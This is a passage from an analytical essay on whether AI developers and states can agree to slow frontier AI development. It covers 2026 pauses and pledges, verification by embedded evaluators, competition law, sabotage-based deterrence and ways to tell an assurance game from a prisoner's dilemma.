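It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail, but it was not among those they compared with people. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They call their findings exploratory. A simulated race between language models is therefore a poor guide to what companies will do, although the results would matter if a company took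 advice from such a model on how fast to go.

### What developers did in 2026

Public statements, such as September's endorsements of a slower pace, are the weakest evidence, because developers give up almost nothing by making them. They could still build some trust if the developers are in an assurance game. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the employees' letter. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted companies to start designing the arrangements before the government became involved.

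On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to "self-police". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios column, says there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The vague "joint guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on are even harder to assess. Outsiders can learn from a promise which game the parties are in only if they can tell what each party has given up and whether that depends on the others doing the same.

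Pauses are better evidence because a company gives something up when it pauses, but the reason for the pause matters. A company that stops after its own system has misbehaved may be protecting itself from another accident. It would have the same reason to stop without competitors, so its decision is weak evidence about whether rivals can cooperate. A company that slows down because a rival has promised to do the same, and says it will speed up again if the rival cheats, is behaving like the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe.

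UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest delay is to the pretraining of its next flagship model. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it, that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and similar work, and more than 100 other employees are following.

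Anthropic didn't wait for a rival to join it, and it had already paused some of its riskier training alone earlier in the year. This counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for any developer to slow down by itself. But the six-week delay is short, and smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic may also have expected the delay to improve its product, in which case it gave up less than it seems.

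Investors didn't punish the decision at first. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to a longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The rise may have had other causes, since a broker recommended the shares and an index provider added the company on the same day. But the article also reports that Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues slowing down is in the developers' financial interest, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. If he is right, a developer loses less by holding back alone than most accounts of the race assume. Investors might react differently to a longer pause.

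Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic had also pushed back its release schedule for frontier models, but a developer can delay a release and continue training. If it keeps improving an unreleased model, it adds to the hidden progress that makes pacing harder to sustain. Rivals who see only the delay can't tell whether the developer has slowed its training too.

In one clearer case of reciprocity, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and OpenAI promised to match it. That agreement concerns openness rather than speed, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need openness before they can safely slow down together.

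### Checking what developers do

To agree on a pace, AI developers need a way to measure it, and they don't yet have one that works across companies. UA.News reports that OpenAI wants to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit in steps as companies prove that their safeguards work. OpenAI proposes measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so one company's figures are hard to compare with another's. A developer could also stay within a limit on text prediction while its systems became much better at research or hacking.

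Amodei's proposal for a waiting period avoids some of this difficulty. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a markedly more capable model to improve the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work. If each generation takes six months to build with the previous one's help, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months at most. Evaluators inside the company could check who was using the new model and for what. They would still need some measure of capability, because a company could describe a major advance as a minor update.

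Embedded evaluators are the most promising tool for agreements between companies in one country. They can see internal models before release, which shortens the time a developer can cheat before being detected. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, information leads developers to hold back only because a rival would respond to it. If evaluators must keep their findings secret or take a year to report them, a developer could still cheat and keep its lead. Evaluators' contracts should therefore specify what they will report, to whom and how quickly.

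International checks are harder, because a government that lets inspectors into its data centres exposes military and commercial secrets. A treaty could start with what each side can observe without entering the other's buildings, such as large chip purchases or the construction of new data centres. Such monitoring would reveal preparations for a race more reliably than it would reveal what existing machines are doing, so it is better suited to slow, long-term limits than to a ban on a particular training run.

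### Agreements, laws and competition policy

Developers who hold back by watching and responding to each other face less legal risk than those who make an explicit pact, because American courts generally allow companies to watch each other and independently make similar choices. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never have to agree on anything. In practice, however, developers would have to build trust by explaining their intentions, choosing a common measure and sharing what evaluators find, and a court could treat those steps as evidence of an agreement.

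UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A clear answer would help even if no agreement followed, because a developer that doesn't want to slow down can currently blame competition law, and outsiders can't tell whether that is its real reason.

Unlike voluntary pacing, a law could bind domestic companies that prefer racing whatever their rivals do, and it could slow down companies that all prefer racing because they ignore the harm to others. Amodei wants a federal law that allows a regulator to block the training or release of dangerous models, with states free to set stricter rules. According to UA.News, OpenAI has not said what part the government should play or what should happen to a company that breaks the limits. Without government enforcement or set penalties, its proposal depends on developers keeping their word or punishing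 one another by racing.

Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where that begins. If the threshold is too high, companies just below it can catch up and then race, and if it is too low, it gives some support to David Sacks's objection, quoted by Ya Libnan, that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small developers can't. An American law also doesn't bind Chinese developers, whatever the threshold.

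### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher remedy for races between countries in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, physical attacks on data centres. Fudenberg and Koh mention this as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China, but don't include it in their model.

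The threat would be most useful when a country couldn't catch up by racing. In the earlier table, racing alone is worth 10 and pacing together is worth 5. Suppose sabotage would reduce the racer's result to 2. Racing is then worse than pacing together only if the racer thinks its rival has more than about a 63% chance of detecting and disabling the project.

This kind of deterrence doesn't need trust, a treaty or a shared view of the danger. But it depends on knowing what the other side is doing, and mistakes do far more harm than under an inspection agreement. If there were a 5% chance each year of a state attacking an ordinary data centre that it mistook for a forbidden project, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would be about 40%. The victim might retaliate with more than a cyberattack. States would also have a reason to hide and fortify their data centres, which would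 make any later agreement harder to verify.

Sabotage therefore looks like a poor substitute for verification. It may be useful as a last resort if each side already believes the other could carry it out, since both would then have a reason to prefer inspections. Private companies can't legally use it.

### Finding out which game it is

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) takes a much gloomier view than Fudenberg and Koh. He argues that racing is the best choice for an AI developer whatever its rivals do, and that coordination is harder than it was for nuclear weapons, partly because outsiders can't verify what developers are doing. He cites the Russia-Ukraine war, in which each side went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. Dasdan is right to stress verification, but the drone comparison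 assumes the point in dispute, since neither army expected its own drones to destroy both sides. Racing may not be the best choice for a developer that expects a disaster to ruin it along with its rivals.

A developer's response to learning that a rival has actually slowed down would be much better evidence. It should slow down too, or at least stop accelerating, if they are in an assurance game, but use the opportunity to get ahead if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's delay provides a small test of this kind. If competitors bring forward their own training runs before January, that would suggest they prefer to exploit restraint, while postponing them would suggest the opposite, unless technical problems or their own accidents explain the timing.

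A conditional offer would be a cleaner test. One developer could publicly commit to delay its next large training run by 90 days if named rivals did the same and evaluators confirmed it. The offer would lapse if anyone refused, so a careful company could accept it without being left behind. Rivals should be free to propose other evaluators, since one might refuse because it distrusted those chosen. If the government had also removed the legal risk first, a refusal would show that a rival preferred to race even when the others would stop.

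Each developer could also give evaluators confidential estimates of the yearly risk from racing, the revenue it would lose by slowing down alone, and the revenue it would lose if everyone slowed down. The evaluators could then publish only whether most companies preferred a joint slowdown. Companies might skew their estimates to influence regulators, so evaluators should check them against internal forecasts and budgets prepared for other purposes.

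Laboratory experiments could show which arrangements make restraint last, though they can't identify the game that real companies are in. Researchers could make a disaster wipe out both players' earnings and include risks low enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. They could give one randomly chosen player a head start to test whether falling behind causes recklessness. They could also vary how long a player's moves stay hidden from the rival. If short delays ended cooperation even when the danger was high, agreements between developers would need much faster inspection than Fudenberg and Koh's example suggests.
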